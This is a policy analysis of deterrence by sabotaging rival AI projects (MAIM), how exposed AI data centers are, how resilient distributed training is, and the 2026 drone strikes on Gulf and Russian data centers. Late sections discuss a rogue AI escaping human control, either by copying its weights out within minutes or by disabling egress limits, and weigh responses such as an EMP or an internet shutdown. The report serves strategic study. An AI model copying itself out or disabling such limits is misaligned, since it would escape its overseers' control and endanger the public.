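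A threat to block a project can deter without any threat to punish. But the proposed escalation ladder still requires the rival to recognize sabotage and know who did it, because each act is meant to warn that worse will follow. If engineers blame a software bug for a failed training run, their government receives no warning. If they correctly suspect sabotage but blame the wrong country, they attribute the warning to a government that didn't send it. Russia, which has little AI of its own to lose, could damage an American project and leave the United States angry at China.

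### When a strike would pay

A simple rule shows what a government would have to weigh. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the writers on MAIM. Let L be the loss the government fears from a rival's project, and p the chance that the project will cause this loss if nobody interferes. Let q be the chance that a strike would avert the loss, and c the cost of striking, including retaliation. On average, the government gains by striking if

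q × p × L > c

Suppose a state faces a 0.2 probability (p) of a loss (L) of 100, and a strike would have a cost (c) of 5. If the strike has an even chance of averting the loss (q = 0.5), its expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10, twice its cost, so it is worthwhile. If q is only 0.1 because the rival has backups and spare sites, the expected benefit is 2, less than the cost, so the strike is not.

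The numbers are invented, but the rule explains why a state would start at the bottom of the escalation ladder. A cyberattack with the same 0.1 chance of success is still worthwhile if c is 1, since its expected benefit is 2. Moving data centers away from cities lowers c, because a strike kills fewer people and provokes less anger. This makes the threat of a strike more believable, which MAIM needs, but it also means that a government will strike on weaker suspicions. With q at 0.5, a strike is worthwhile only if p is above 0.1 when c is 5, but p need only be above 0.04 when c is 2.

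The two governments will rarely agree about p. Suppose the state with the AI project knows that it has no plans for conquest and puts p at 0.05. It calculates that its rival would gain 2.5 from a strike and lose 5, concludes that the rival is bluffing, and carries on. The rival cannot see those intentions and puts p at 0.2, so it expects to gain much more than it loses, and it attacks. Both governments reasoned correctly from what they believed, yet they are now in a crisis that both wanted to avoid. If they had shared an estimate, the first would have stopped if it was high, and the second would have held back if it was low.

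*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that rivals will probably reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, since a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its own systems are compromised.

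States will also differ in how much they fear losing. If an American project got ahead, China might hope to catch up, but Russia could hardly expect to. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI program might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. A standoff between the two AI leaders could therefore look stable to both and still end in an attack by another country.

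### Can a state see the danger coming?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks governments will estimate p badly. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he grants that spies can track chips, computing power and data centers, but doubts that these reveal how close a country is to superintelligence. Progress also depends on better algorithms, which can't be seen from above. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it had built with much less infrastructure than its American competitors used. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said the release surprised them.

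He describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that China was trying to build superintelligence, and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing program. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until China had won. The second mistake looks so much worse than the first that a nervous government will lean toward attacking. If each side also knows the other is leaning that way, each has a further reason to attack first.

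More aggressive spying creates its own problems, because an intelligence service that gets close enough to a lab to judge its progress can also copy its methods. The lab's government cannot tell whether the spies came to maintain deterrence or to catch up. It also has a motive to publish false information that makes its AI look less advanced. Arnold nevertheless thinks MAIM could work if states watched a wider range of signs and agreed on clear thresholds.

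Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict but say critics are blaming MAIM for a danger that comes from racing to superintelligence at all. They argue that two racing states that cannot see each other will be tempted to attack with or without MAIM, and that its inspections and agreed red lines would at least help. This is a fair defense of the inspections, but it doesn't help much with the threats, because a government that has announced it will attack on certain signs is under more pressure to act when it thinks it sees them. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made this objection in a 2025 response to the paper. They feared that each side would scrutinize the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

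Deterrence through sabotage depends heavily on how gradually the danger appears. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, and cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals plenty of time to intervene. Abecassis thinks the process could plausibly move too fast for outsiders to identify it and respond. He also doubts that the line is sharp, since AI's contribution to AI research grows a little with every model. More recently, Rendall and colleagues write that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering behind new AI. A government that waits for humans to drop out of the research altogether may therefore find no clear moment at which to act.

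Critics call this salami slicing, in which a rival advances in many small steps, none of them worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Similarly, Delaney points out that Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down a Russian jet, but would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

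These examples show that vague threats can deter some acts. In both, though, the forbidden act is obviously hostile, and a pilot knows when he has crossed a border. A company training a slightly better model is doing what it did last year, and its government may not know that this is the model a rival state won't tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states should keep talking and that, if all else fails, a mild act of sabotage will make the objection clear. That might work if the targeted state knows who carried out the sabotage and there is time for another warning.

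### Would sabotage stop anyone?

Deterrence theory separates denial, which persuades a rival that an attempt will fail, from punishment, which persuades it that retaliation would outweigh the benefits of success. Denial is usually more stable and less likely to escalate. Abecassis classes sabotage of an AI project as denial but argues that it would only delay the project. Developers monitor their training runs and can restore an earlier copy if someone corrupts one. An attacker using computer worms or missiles would have trouble reaching enough of the hardware. He doubts that a delay would deter a government that thinks it is competing for permanent security or world dominance. To deter such a government, the attacker would have to threaten broader punishment, which is the most dangerous part of the escalation ladder.

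Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr add that a threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to obey. The state loses its AI project whether it stops or its rival carries out the threat, but defiance leaves a chance that the sabotage will fail. Mazarr also says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that whoever reached superintelligence first could block the other's attack.

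Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that will not stop. The rival would have to spend heavily on defenses, leaving less for research. If the threats focus on the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, it may choose safer ones. And if it continues despite warnings, negotiations and mild sabotage, other states will have learned how determined it is before they decide whether to escalate. They also doubt that a state expecting such resistance would continue regardless of the consequences.

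Much of this is sensible, but it is a smaller claim than the original. A strategy that slows a race and reveals the racers' intentions is worth having, but it leaves open what happens if a rival's intentions turn out to be bad. The "sober next steps" at that point would presumably include the kinetic attacks that the first paper's strategy was meant to avoid.

The argument that obedience gains nothing is also incomplete, because a state that stops voluntarily can lose less than one that is struck. It keeps its buildings, chips and existing models, and it can ask its rival to stop as well. If the rival agrees, the state no longer has to fear that the rival will reach advanced AI first. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would also be willing to limit its own. The threat of sabotage is much stronger when paired with an offer to do so. If China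 sabotaged American AI while building as fast as it could at home, Americans would see an attempt to win the race and would have little reason to cooperate.

Sabotage that delays a state's AI program might let a close rival take the lead. But an attacker with no serious AI program of its own would gain only time, and would have to repeat the attack indefinitely while the victim improved its defenses.

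### Would anyone dare?

A threat also needs a government willing to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering even the middle rungs of the ladder would have to take this into account, and a missile strike on American soil would be far riskier. He might prefer possible domination by the United States to probable war with it. In terms of the rule, the United States can deter an attack by raising c.

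They sketch this as a strategy for Washington, which would promise massive retaliation for any attack on American AI, harden the data centers, and keep rivals guessing about how advanced the work is. They admit it would be risky, but they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. If both countries adopted it, each would be trying to build superintelligence while threatening retaliation and knowing very little about the other's progress. The most persuasive part of Hendrycks and Khoja's case is their prediction that an opaque, hardened race would end in panic and uncontrolled escalation.

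Current norms are also an obstacle, because governments regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the RAND team's description of threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that those words fit the bid for dominance and that stopping it is self-defense. It may not count as self-defense under the law on the use of force.

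There are few signs so far that officials think this way. Mazarr (2026) says American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. He adds that most reports on Chinese official views describe experts who expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. The defense scholar Erica Lonergan, in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), gives MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI among technologists. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such doubts that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on rivals' AI or prepare attacks against it, since this is their job even when the stakes are low. That is probably true of the preparations, but political leaders decide whether to attack, and they have more to lose.

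Delaney has tried to quantify this prediction in three steps, for the case in which the United States leads and China does the sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

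These are one researcher's guesses, and the product is sensitive to them: at 80% for each step, it would be 51%. The same figures imply something he does not dwell on. The chance that China attacks successfully and the United States refuses to back down is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. So for every three futures in which MAIM works as its authors hope, there are about two in which China has attacked American AI and neither side has given way. Not all of those would end in a major war, but it is a poor ratio for a strategy whose purpose is stability. (The steps are not really independent, either. If China expects the United States to stand firm, it is less likely to attack in the first place.)

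### Reassurance and resilience

Other strategists would rather make an attack less tempting. Patell and Guest propose that the United States try to convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained the power to do so. This would amount to lowering the rival's p. Hendrycks and Khoja say states cannot trust each other that far, and Patell and Guest concede that a believable promise would be hard to make. The gains from superintelligence might be so large that breaking any promise would be worth the embarrassment, and a president who meant the promise could be succeeded by one who did not.

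They think the problem is easier in realistic conditions, when a rival is unsure that dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that Americans would abuse it. Reassurance then only has to reduce the rival's fear below the level at which it would attack. In the earlier example, with q at 0.5 and c at 5, cutting p from 0.2 to 0.09 would be enough. They suggest, among other measures, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how American AI models behave. A foreign government would need a way to check that the models followed those rules and that later versions still did.

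Mazarr prefers to lower q. Under his plan, Resilient Equilibrium, both countries would pledge not to attack each other's AI, and each would make its own harder to destroy by dispersing, concealing and defending it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry, inspired by the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry. If a strike is bound to fail, neither country has a reason to launch one, and a false alarm does less harm.

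Mazarr is comfortable with this because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, years earlier in some fields than in others, with no single moment at which one country could seize control. In that case, hardly anyone would need to make threats. But if he is wrong, his plan removes one of the few ways to stop a reckless project. There is also a tension in his wanting the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding parts of its own. If China followed the same policy, each country would see less of the other's work and have to guess at more of it.

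Barnett and Scher compare a world of mutual sabotage with other possible futures and rate its risk of war as high and its risk of losing control of AI as medium. They think such a world could be stable if states can detect and stop a forbidden project faster than one can be completed, and that states could widen this margin by allowing more monitoring and dismantling some data centers and chip factories. But they point out that deterrence between rivals addresses only some of the reasons for building dangerous AI. Even if the United States and China could guarantee never to use AI to dominate each other, both might still rush toward superintelligence for the money.

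## How exposed AI data centers are, and what survives the loss of one

People who debate sabotage usually assume that an attack would work. An attack works only if the attacker gets through a data center's defenses and the loss of the site sets back the AI project that uses it. A great power could probably get through the defenses, but setting back the project is harder because much of what it needs exists elsewhere.

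### Why a single site is hard to protect

In October 2026, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations said that data centers are exposed to attack by their size, their fixed location, and the way their systems depend on one another. Data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, a little under two American football fields, but AI sites can be much larger. The original plan for OpenAI's Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates covered ten square miles, though the country is reportedly reviewing that plan. Most data centers are above ground and hard to hide, and unlike bombers, they can't be moved when a threat appears.

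Chips need constant power and cooling, so damage to the power or cooling equipment can idle a whole building of undamaged chips. But the owner can restart the chips after repairs or move them to another site, so a strike that takes a data center offline may destroy much less than its full value.

The most alarming published assessment is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Harris and Harris, of the consulting firm Gladstone AI, visited an AI data center in November 2024 with former special forces operators, one of whom thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security told them it would take at least six months, and perhaps a year, to get the roughly $2 billion facility back online. Harris and Harris withheld the method and the component, but say that simple, cheap additions would block the cheapest versions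 of the attack.

These are rough estimates about one site, and outsiders can't check them because much of the text is redacted. The brothers also have a stake in the subject. Gladstone advises the US government on AI security, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, and the brothers write in their study that a national superintelligence project would need a new, secure data center. But the repair time came from the site's head of security, who had little reason to exaggerate it. Martin also concludes that data centers are hard to defend and replace. He has no obvious commercial stake, though his job is to look for national security risks.

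### How long a replacement takes

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a large AI site costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware. Gigawatt-scale sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

Rebuilding could be faster than building from nothing because the owner already has the land and may be able to keep the grid connection. Keeping the connection matters because American requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* But Harris and Harris report that many critical components are on back-order for years. A government could move an important project to the front of the line, and a large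 company could take equipment from its less important sites.

Replacing the chips in a destroyed data center might be easier than their price suggests, at least for an American company. Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It estimates that about 16 million of these were running, assuming that chips enter use around three months after sale. That leaves about 4 million in transit or awaiting installation. The site with the most computing power in November 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, had about 1.1 million, according to Epoch AI. An owner with enough money and political support could therefore replace the lost chips with ones meant for other customers. This would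 be much harder for a country under export controls, and Martin expects Russia to struggle to replace the American-designed chips in the Yandex sites that Ukraine hit.

The owner would also fall behind while rebuilding. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the world's largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, a company that spent a year restoring the largest data center would end up with less than a third of the computing power of the new largest one.

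### Missile defense, hardening and burial

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) states that above-ground data centers "cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles" and that building underground takes three to five times longer, but it cites no source for either claim.

The claim about missiles is too strong if taken literally. Hypersonic means faster than five times the speed of sound. Long-range ballistic missiles also reach such speeds, and Israel says its defenses stopped most of those that Iran fired in June 2025. In May 2023, Ukraine used an American Patriot battery to shoot down a Kinzhal, which Russia advertises as hypersonic. Defenders have much less experience stopping the weapons that worry them most, which can steer within the atmosphere at these speeds and so follow a path that is hard to predict.

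The claim is closer to the truth if it means that no defense is reliable enough. Suppose a defender has a 90% chance of stopping each missile, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all ten missiles in a salvo is then 0.9^10, or about 35%. One hit might shut down part of a campus of many buildings for months, but it would not destroy the whole campus.

The main obstacle to defending a site is that armies have few air defense batteries, and cities and air bases need them too. Money is a smaller problem, since a Patriot battery with its missiles costs around $1 billion, about 3% of the price of OpenAI's site in Abilene. Even an imperfect defense would help, because an attacker would need more and better weapons, which weaker states and armed groups don't have.

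Owners can also harden the site itself. Harris and Harris suggest starting with prototypes as small as a single GPU or a group of eight, so that testers can find design flaws before anyone builds at full scale. They want to make attacks difficult enough that investigators can tell who was responsible, so that the victim can credibly threaten to retaliate, but they do not expect to make a data center impenetrable. Edouard Harris told TIME that dozens of existing sites could become "stranded assets" because their owners could not upgrade them to the necessary standard.

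Burying a data center protects it better against missiles. The claim that this takes three to five times longer is plausible but untested, because nobody is publicly known to have built a gigawatt-scale data center underground. Smaller underground sites exist, such as the Lefdal center in a former Norwegian mine, but reusing a mine avoids most of the digging. Hendrycks and colleagues add that burial raises costs and makes cooling and later expansion harder. A gigawatt site turns about a gigawatt of electricity into heat that it has to release at the surface, so some of its equipment would remain exposed.

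If the multiplier is right, a site like Abilene would take six to ten years to build underground instead of two. Even the shortest delay would be four years, and the largest sites would grow more than a hundredfold in that time if they kept doubling every seven months. The trend probably won't last that long. But even if building underground only doubled the construction time, a company in a close race would hesitate to bury its main site and would more likely protect itself by spreading its work over several places.

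### Spreading the work

The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for more data centers to increase redundancy, which would require more power plants and faster permits. Finished models are easy to spread across sites because each site can hold its own copy, but training is harder to spread out.

The simplest method is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and uses its own share of a batch of training data to calculate how the model's weights should change. The sites then combine their calculations and apply the same update to every copy before the next batch begins.

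Epoch AI used this method to design a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and the exchange between sites would take less than a quarter of a second. A 100-day run would therefore take at most five days longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, adding less than 1% to the $90 billion construction cost.

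Developers have already trained models across more than one site. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, split between two sites about 1,000 kilometers apart, and kept over 96% of the efficiency of a single site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of a model trained across several sites, and warns that the trend makes training runs harder to detect and shut down.

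Spreading a training run across several sites does not by itself protect it from attack. Under ordinary data parallelism, every site waits for the others, so losing one halts them all until engineers rearrange the work. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that avoids this by dividing the chips into "islands" that exchange results less often and don't have to wait for each other. When the team disabled whole islands, the rest kept training, and the missing ones rejoined later. In simulations with many hardware failures, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 27% for ordinary data parallelism.

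The team also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, using 2 to 5 gigabits per second of bandwidth, which is roughly what existing connections between data centers can provide. That model is tiny by current standards, so the experiment does not show that the largest runs could survive the loss of a site equally well, but it does make it risky to assume that they couldn't.

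Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that training over the internet on thousands of scattered computers lags far behind the leading models. A dispersed project would therefore still need large buildings that governments could find. Companies also prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for it, because multiple sites complicate the engineering and require more permits. But if using multiple sites adds less than 1% to construction costs, a credible threat of missile strikes could easily persuade companies to spread out, which would make the strikes less effective.

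### How concentrated AI computing is

Colossus 2 has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 7% of the roughly 16 million running worldwide at the end of 2025. Its true share is smaller because the world total has grown since. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts 44% of the world's AI computing in 86 sites, an average of about half a percent each. Epoch AI has not mapped the rest.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), five leading American AI developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the AI computing capacity then running. OpenAI used the most, an estimated 1.7 million, give or take about half a million, and it rents nearly all of this from cloud companies.

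How much one strike would hurt therefore depends on which developer it hits. Google has AI hardware at more than a dozen large sites on Epoch AI's list, and could lose one without losing most of its capacity. A developer with only one or two campuses would be hurt much more. Chinese sites tend to be smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A Chinese developer would lose fewer chips with any one building, but it would also have fewer elsewhere to fall back on.

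Ownership of AI computing is much more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. In principle, the US government could shut down most of the world's AI chips by giving orders to these companies, while an attacker with missiles would have to destroy well over a hundred sites to do the same.

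### What a strike leaves behind

A finished model is easy to copy. If a model has a trillion parameters and its developer stores each in one byte, the file is one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, sending it takes

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. Storing each parameter in two bytes would double the time. Even over the slowest links in Google's experiment, the one-byte version would arrive in a little over an hour. A developer that expected an attack could keep up-to-date copies in several countries at very little cost.

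Running the copy takes few chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the file, and 16 leave some room for the calculations. Training Grok 4 took over 6,000 times as many. Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Even if a coalition enforced that limit perfectly and destroyed every cluster that broke it, someone could still run a model of this size.

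One copy of a model on 16 chips can't do everything a giant site can. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI splits its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving about a billion users, so its services alone need the equivalent of around 870,000 H100s. A country that lost its largest data centers might keep every model and still be unable to offer them to most of its people. Large-scale computing also matters for an intelligence recursion, because a great many copies would have to work at once and run experiments. Destroying a large site could slow that process a lot, even if every file survived.

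A project's code, training data and expertise can also survive, and they become more useful as hardware improves. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could perform 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Retraining GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in March 2023, would therefore occupy the whole site for little more than a day. A model that only one site in the world can train today may be trainable at dozens of sites a few years later, so attackers who want a permanent halt would have to keep finding and striking new targets.

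### Delay, enforcement and containment

How long a rival can delay a developer by attacking its data center depends more on the developer's spare computing capacity than on the damage. For example, if a 100-day training run loses its site on day 60 but has a backup from day 59 in another city, 41 days of work remain. If the developer can move the run to a cluster half as fast, that work takes 82 days and the run finishes on day 142, only 42 days late. If it has no other cluster, it has to wait for repairs or a new building, and the delay could easily exceed a year.

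Most leading developers could probably find another cluster for a run the size of Grok 4's. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 17 times as much computing power as that run used, and could have made room by pausing other research. A run that fills a developer's biggest site is more vulnerable, because the developer has no other site that could continue it at the same speed. Training runs have been growing quickly, so this may become the more common case unless developers spread each run across several sites.

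A strike to enforce a ban would disrupt training for longer if the ban were otherwise working, because the rule-breaker would have no legal cluster to move to and export controls could prevent it from buying new chips. A finished model might still survive, since its owner could send it abroad beforehand.

A strike can contain an AI that humans no longer control only if it happens before a copy gets out. Thirteen minutes is much less time than a government needs to confirm what is happening, consult its lawyers and allies, and order an attack. Operators can lengthen the transfer by limiting how fast data may leave the building. At 10 megabits per second, the same one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to send. This limit costs much less than a missile, but operators have to set it beforehand, and it fails if the AI can disable it.

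AI models already in wide use, such as Claude and ChatGPT, run across multiple data centers, according to Vox. Destroying a single building would therefore not shut them down.

### If the AI has already spread

Vermeer's RAND study considers a rogue AI that has spread around the world. He left out missile strikes on power and computing infrastructure because an initial look suggested they would be difficult to scale up globally. The three options he did examine, which the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, also have serious problems.

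The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which a nuclear warhead explodes in space and creates high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. It is highly uncertain whether this would destroy enough computers. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Vermeer thinks nobody could learn the true effect without setting off a pulse.

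He estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The warheads could not all explode at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses.

The harm to people could be enormous. The pulse might damage the electricity grid more than the data centers, and people would lose communications and computers they needed to fight the AI. If the AI had backups or shielded machines, the attack might even help it. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear war, and might respond in kind. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold, especially for a global attack.

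Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would disrupt finance, traffic control and many industrial systems. It would also be hard, because the world has more than 1,500 exchange points where networks connect and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, along with satellites and private links. Disabling the systems that direct internet traffic would require control over many organizations, some of them abroad, and a capable AI might find ways around the disruption. Vermeer finds that a shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would have to hunt down the remaining copies without the internet.

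The last option is to release specialized AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or delete it from infected machines. This would be more precise than a pulse or a shutdown, but the tools are speculative and could also escape control.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. He sees better options than a nuclear electromagnetic pulse even against an AI whose location is known, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centers or a whole region.

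## Data centers struck in the wars of 2026

Before 2026, no state was known to have bombed a commercial data center on purpose, so estimates of the damage such an attack would cause came from engineers and security consultants. Then Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March, and Ukrainian drones hit five data centers in Russia in October, after Russian attacks on data centers in Ukraine. These attacks showed that cheap drones can shut down a large site within hours, and that some of the damage can last more than six months. But most of the data survived, and apparently so did Russia's best-known AI computers.

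### Amazon's losses in the Gulf

Before sunrise on March 1, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to AWS's account, reported in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the drones "directly struck" the two sites, and another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further harm.

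AWS prepares for accidents by dividing each of its regions into at least three "availability zones". The zones have separate power, cooling and network connections and are up to 100 kilometers apart, so a fire in one should leave the others running. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, and that a power problem disabled one in Bahrain. The design can handle the loss of one zone, but losing two badly impaired the UAE region. Several of the country's largest banks, two payments firms and the ride and delivery app Careem reported disruptions.

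AWS warned immediately that recovery would be slow, but by March 3 it was reporting progress at the UAE sites. In September it announced that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that customers had kept only at two of the damaged facilities, according to Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* breaks down the same announcement by zone and seems to describe a larger loss. It reports that AWS had permanently lost the customer data in one UAE zone and in every Bahrain zone, and was still trying to recover data in the other two UAE zones.

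The March 1 drone strikes may not have caused all of this. That day, only one Bahrain zone failed, and one of the two UAE zones where AWS was still recovering data in September stayed up. Either the first damage was worse than it looked or something later added to it. The case is therefore better evidence of how long a region can take to recover from a war than of what two or three drones can do.

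AWS said most customers resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. The customers who permanently lost data had kept it in only one place. An AI developer could easily avoid this mistake with a finished model, which takes minutes to copy.

### Rival explanations of Iran's motive

Iran's semi-official Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was deliberate and meant to find out how such sites helped the enemy's armed forces and spies (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude, which it has used for intelligence. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian statement, and nobody has shown publicly that the strikes interrupted any military computing.

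There is good reason to doubt that they did. In *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, Murphy, who studies technology and international security at Georgia Tech, points to American rules that require cloud companies to keep government and military data inside the United States or on its military bases, unless they have special permission. He thinks Iran may instead have wanted to punish the UAE for its ties to the United States, alarm investors around the world, or attack a symbol of American business in the Gulf. He also considers the possibility that the data centers were targets of convenience, since they were large and had no air defenses of their own. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE, and those that got through also hit airports and hotels.

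RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* considers it highly likely that Iran chose them deliberately. (RUSI is the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank.) It notes that Iran had hit other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely, and that a data center is easy for such drones to hit. It suggests three motives, which could all have been present:

- to impose costs on the Gulf states and on American technology companies, whose shares matter to the US stock market;
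- to weaken enemy military computing, or at least learn something about it;
- to disrupt daily life and so bring the war home to ordinary people.

RUSI also cites a list of "legitimate targets" that the Iranian news agency Tasnim published after the strikes, which named Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other American companies. The list is weak evidence of what Iran intended on March 1. According to Murphy, an Iranian agency declared such sites "enemy technology infrastructure" only ten days later, after Iran had seen how much attention the strikes attracted.

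If Iran meant to hit the computers behind American military AI, this was probably the first time a state bombed a data center because of the AI running there. Even then, Iran was trying to weaken an enemy already bombing it, and had no evident interest in whether anyone built a more powerful model.

On March 11, a strike also reportedly hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, a state-owned Iranian bank. RUSI notes that American and Israeli attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure included physical and cyber attacks on digital systems. Striking a bank's data center makes more sense as a way to put pressure on an economy than as a response to concerns about AI.

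### What the threat did to AI plans in the Gulf

The Gulf states had been trying to become a world center for AI. According to Kahn, President Trump's tour of the region in May 2025 produced more than $2 trillion in investment pledges, including the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest AI site outside the United States. Amazon had promised $5 billion for an AI hub in Saudi Arabia.

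Iran then threatened the Stargate campus by name, and by September 2026 the UAE was reportedly reviewing its plans for the site. Insurance for data centers in the region became more expensive. AWS has promised to replace its damaged equipment, but Martin points out that AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle can't reasonably assure customers that the attacks won't happen again. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

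This is some of the best available evidence on whether threats can slow the construction of AI data centers, and it suggests that they can. But Iran had unusual advantages. It had just shown that it could and would hit such sites, and the UAE is a small country within easy range. Iran's threat also affected where companies build more than whether they build. A company that gives up on Abu Dhabi can put the same chips in Texas, so a state that wanted less AI worldwide, not just in the Gulf, would gain little. The Gulf also still has the cheap energy, money and location that attracted these companies.

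### Five strikes in eleven days

Russia attacked Ukrainian data centers before Ukraine attacked any in Russia. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, reported that by late September Russia was hitting them repeatedly and calling the result a "mandatory digital detox". Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026) reports that the attacks disrupted internet access and television in Ukraine. Ukraine had already moved critical data to servers in allied European countries, which limited the damage.

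Ukraine's reply began on the night of October 7 to 8, when its drones hit a data center at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. The site belonged to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine along with taxis, deliveries, payments, email and a large cloud business. A second Yandex site, at Kaluga, came under attack on October 9, and a third, at Vladimir, on October 11. On October 14 drones struck a data center at Balakovo that belongs to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank. On October 18 they hit one in St. Petersburg that serves VKontakte, Russia's equivalent of Facebook.

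The first three strikes did the most visible harm. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely and Kaluga lost several modules. It is unclear why the air defenses near the sites failed. An analyst quoted by Fortune said that Russia does not have enough of them to cover a country its size.

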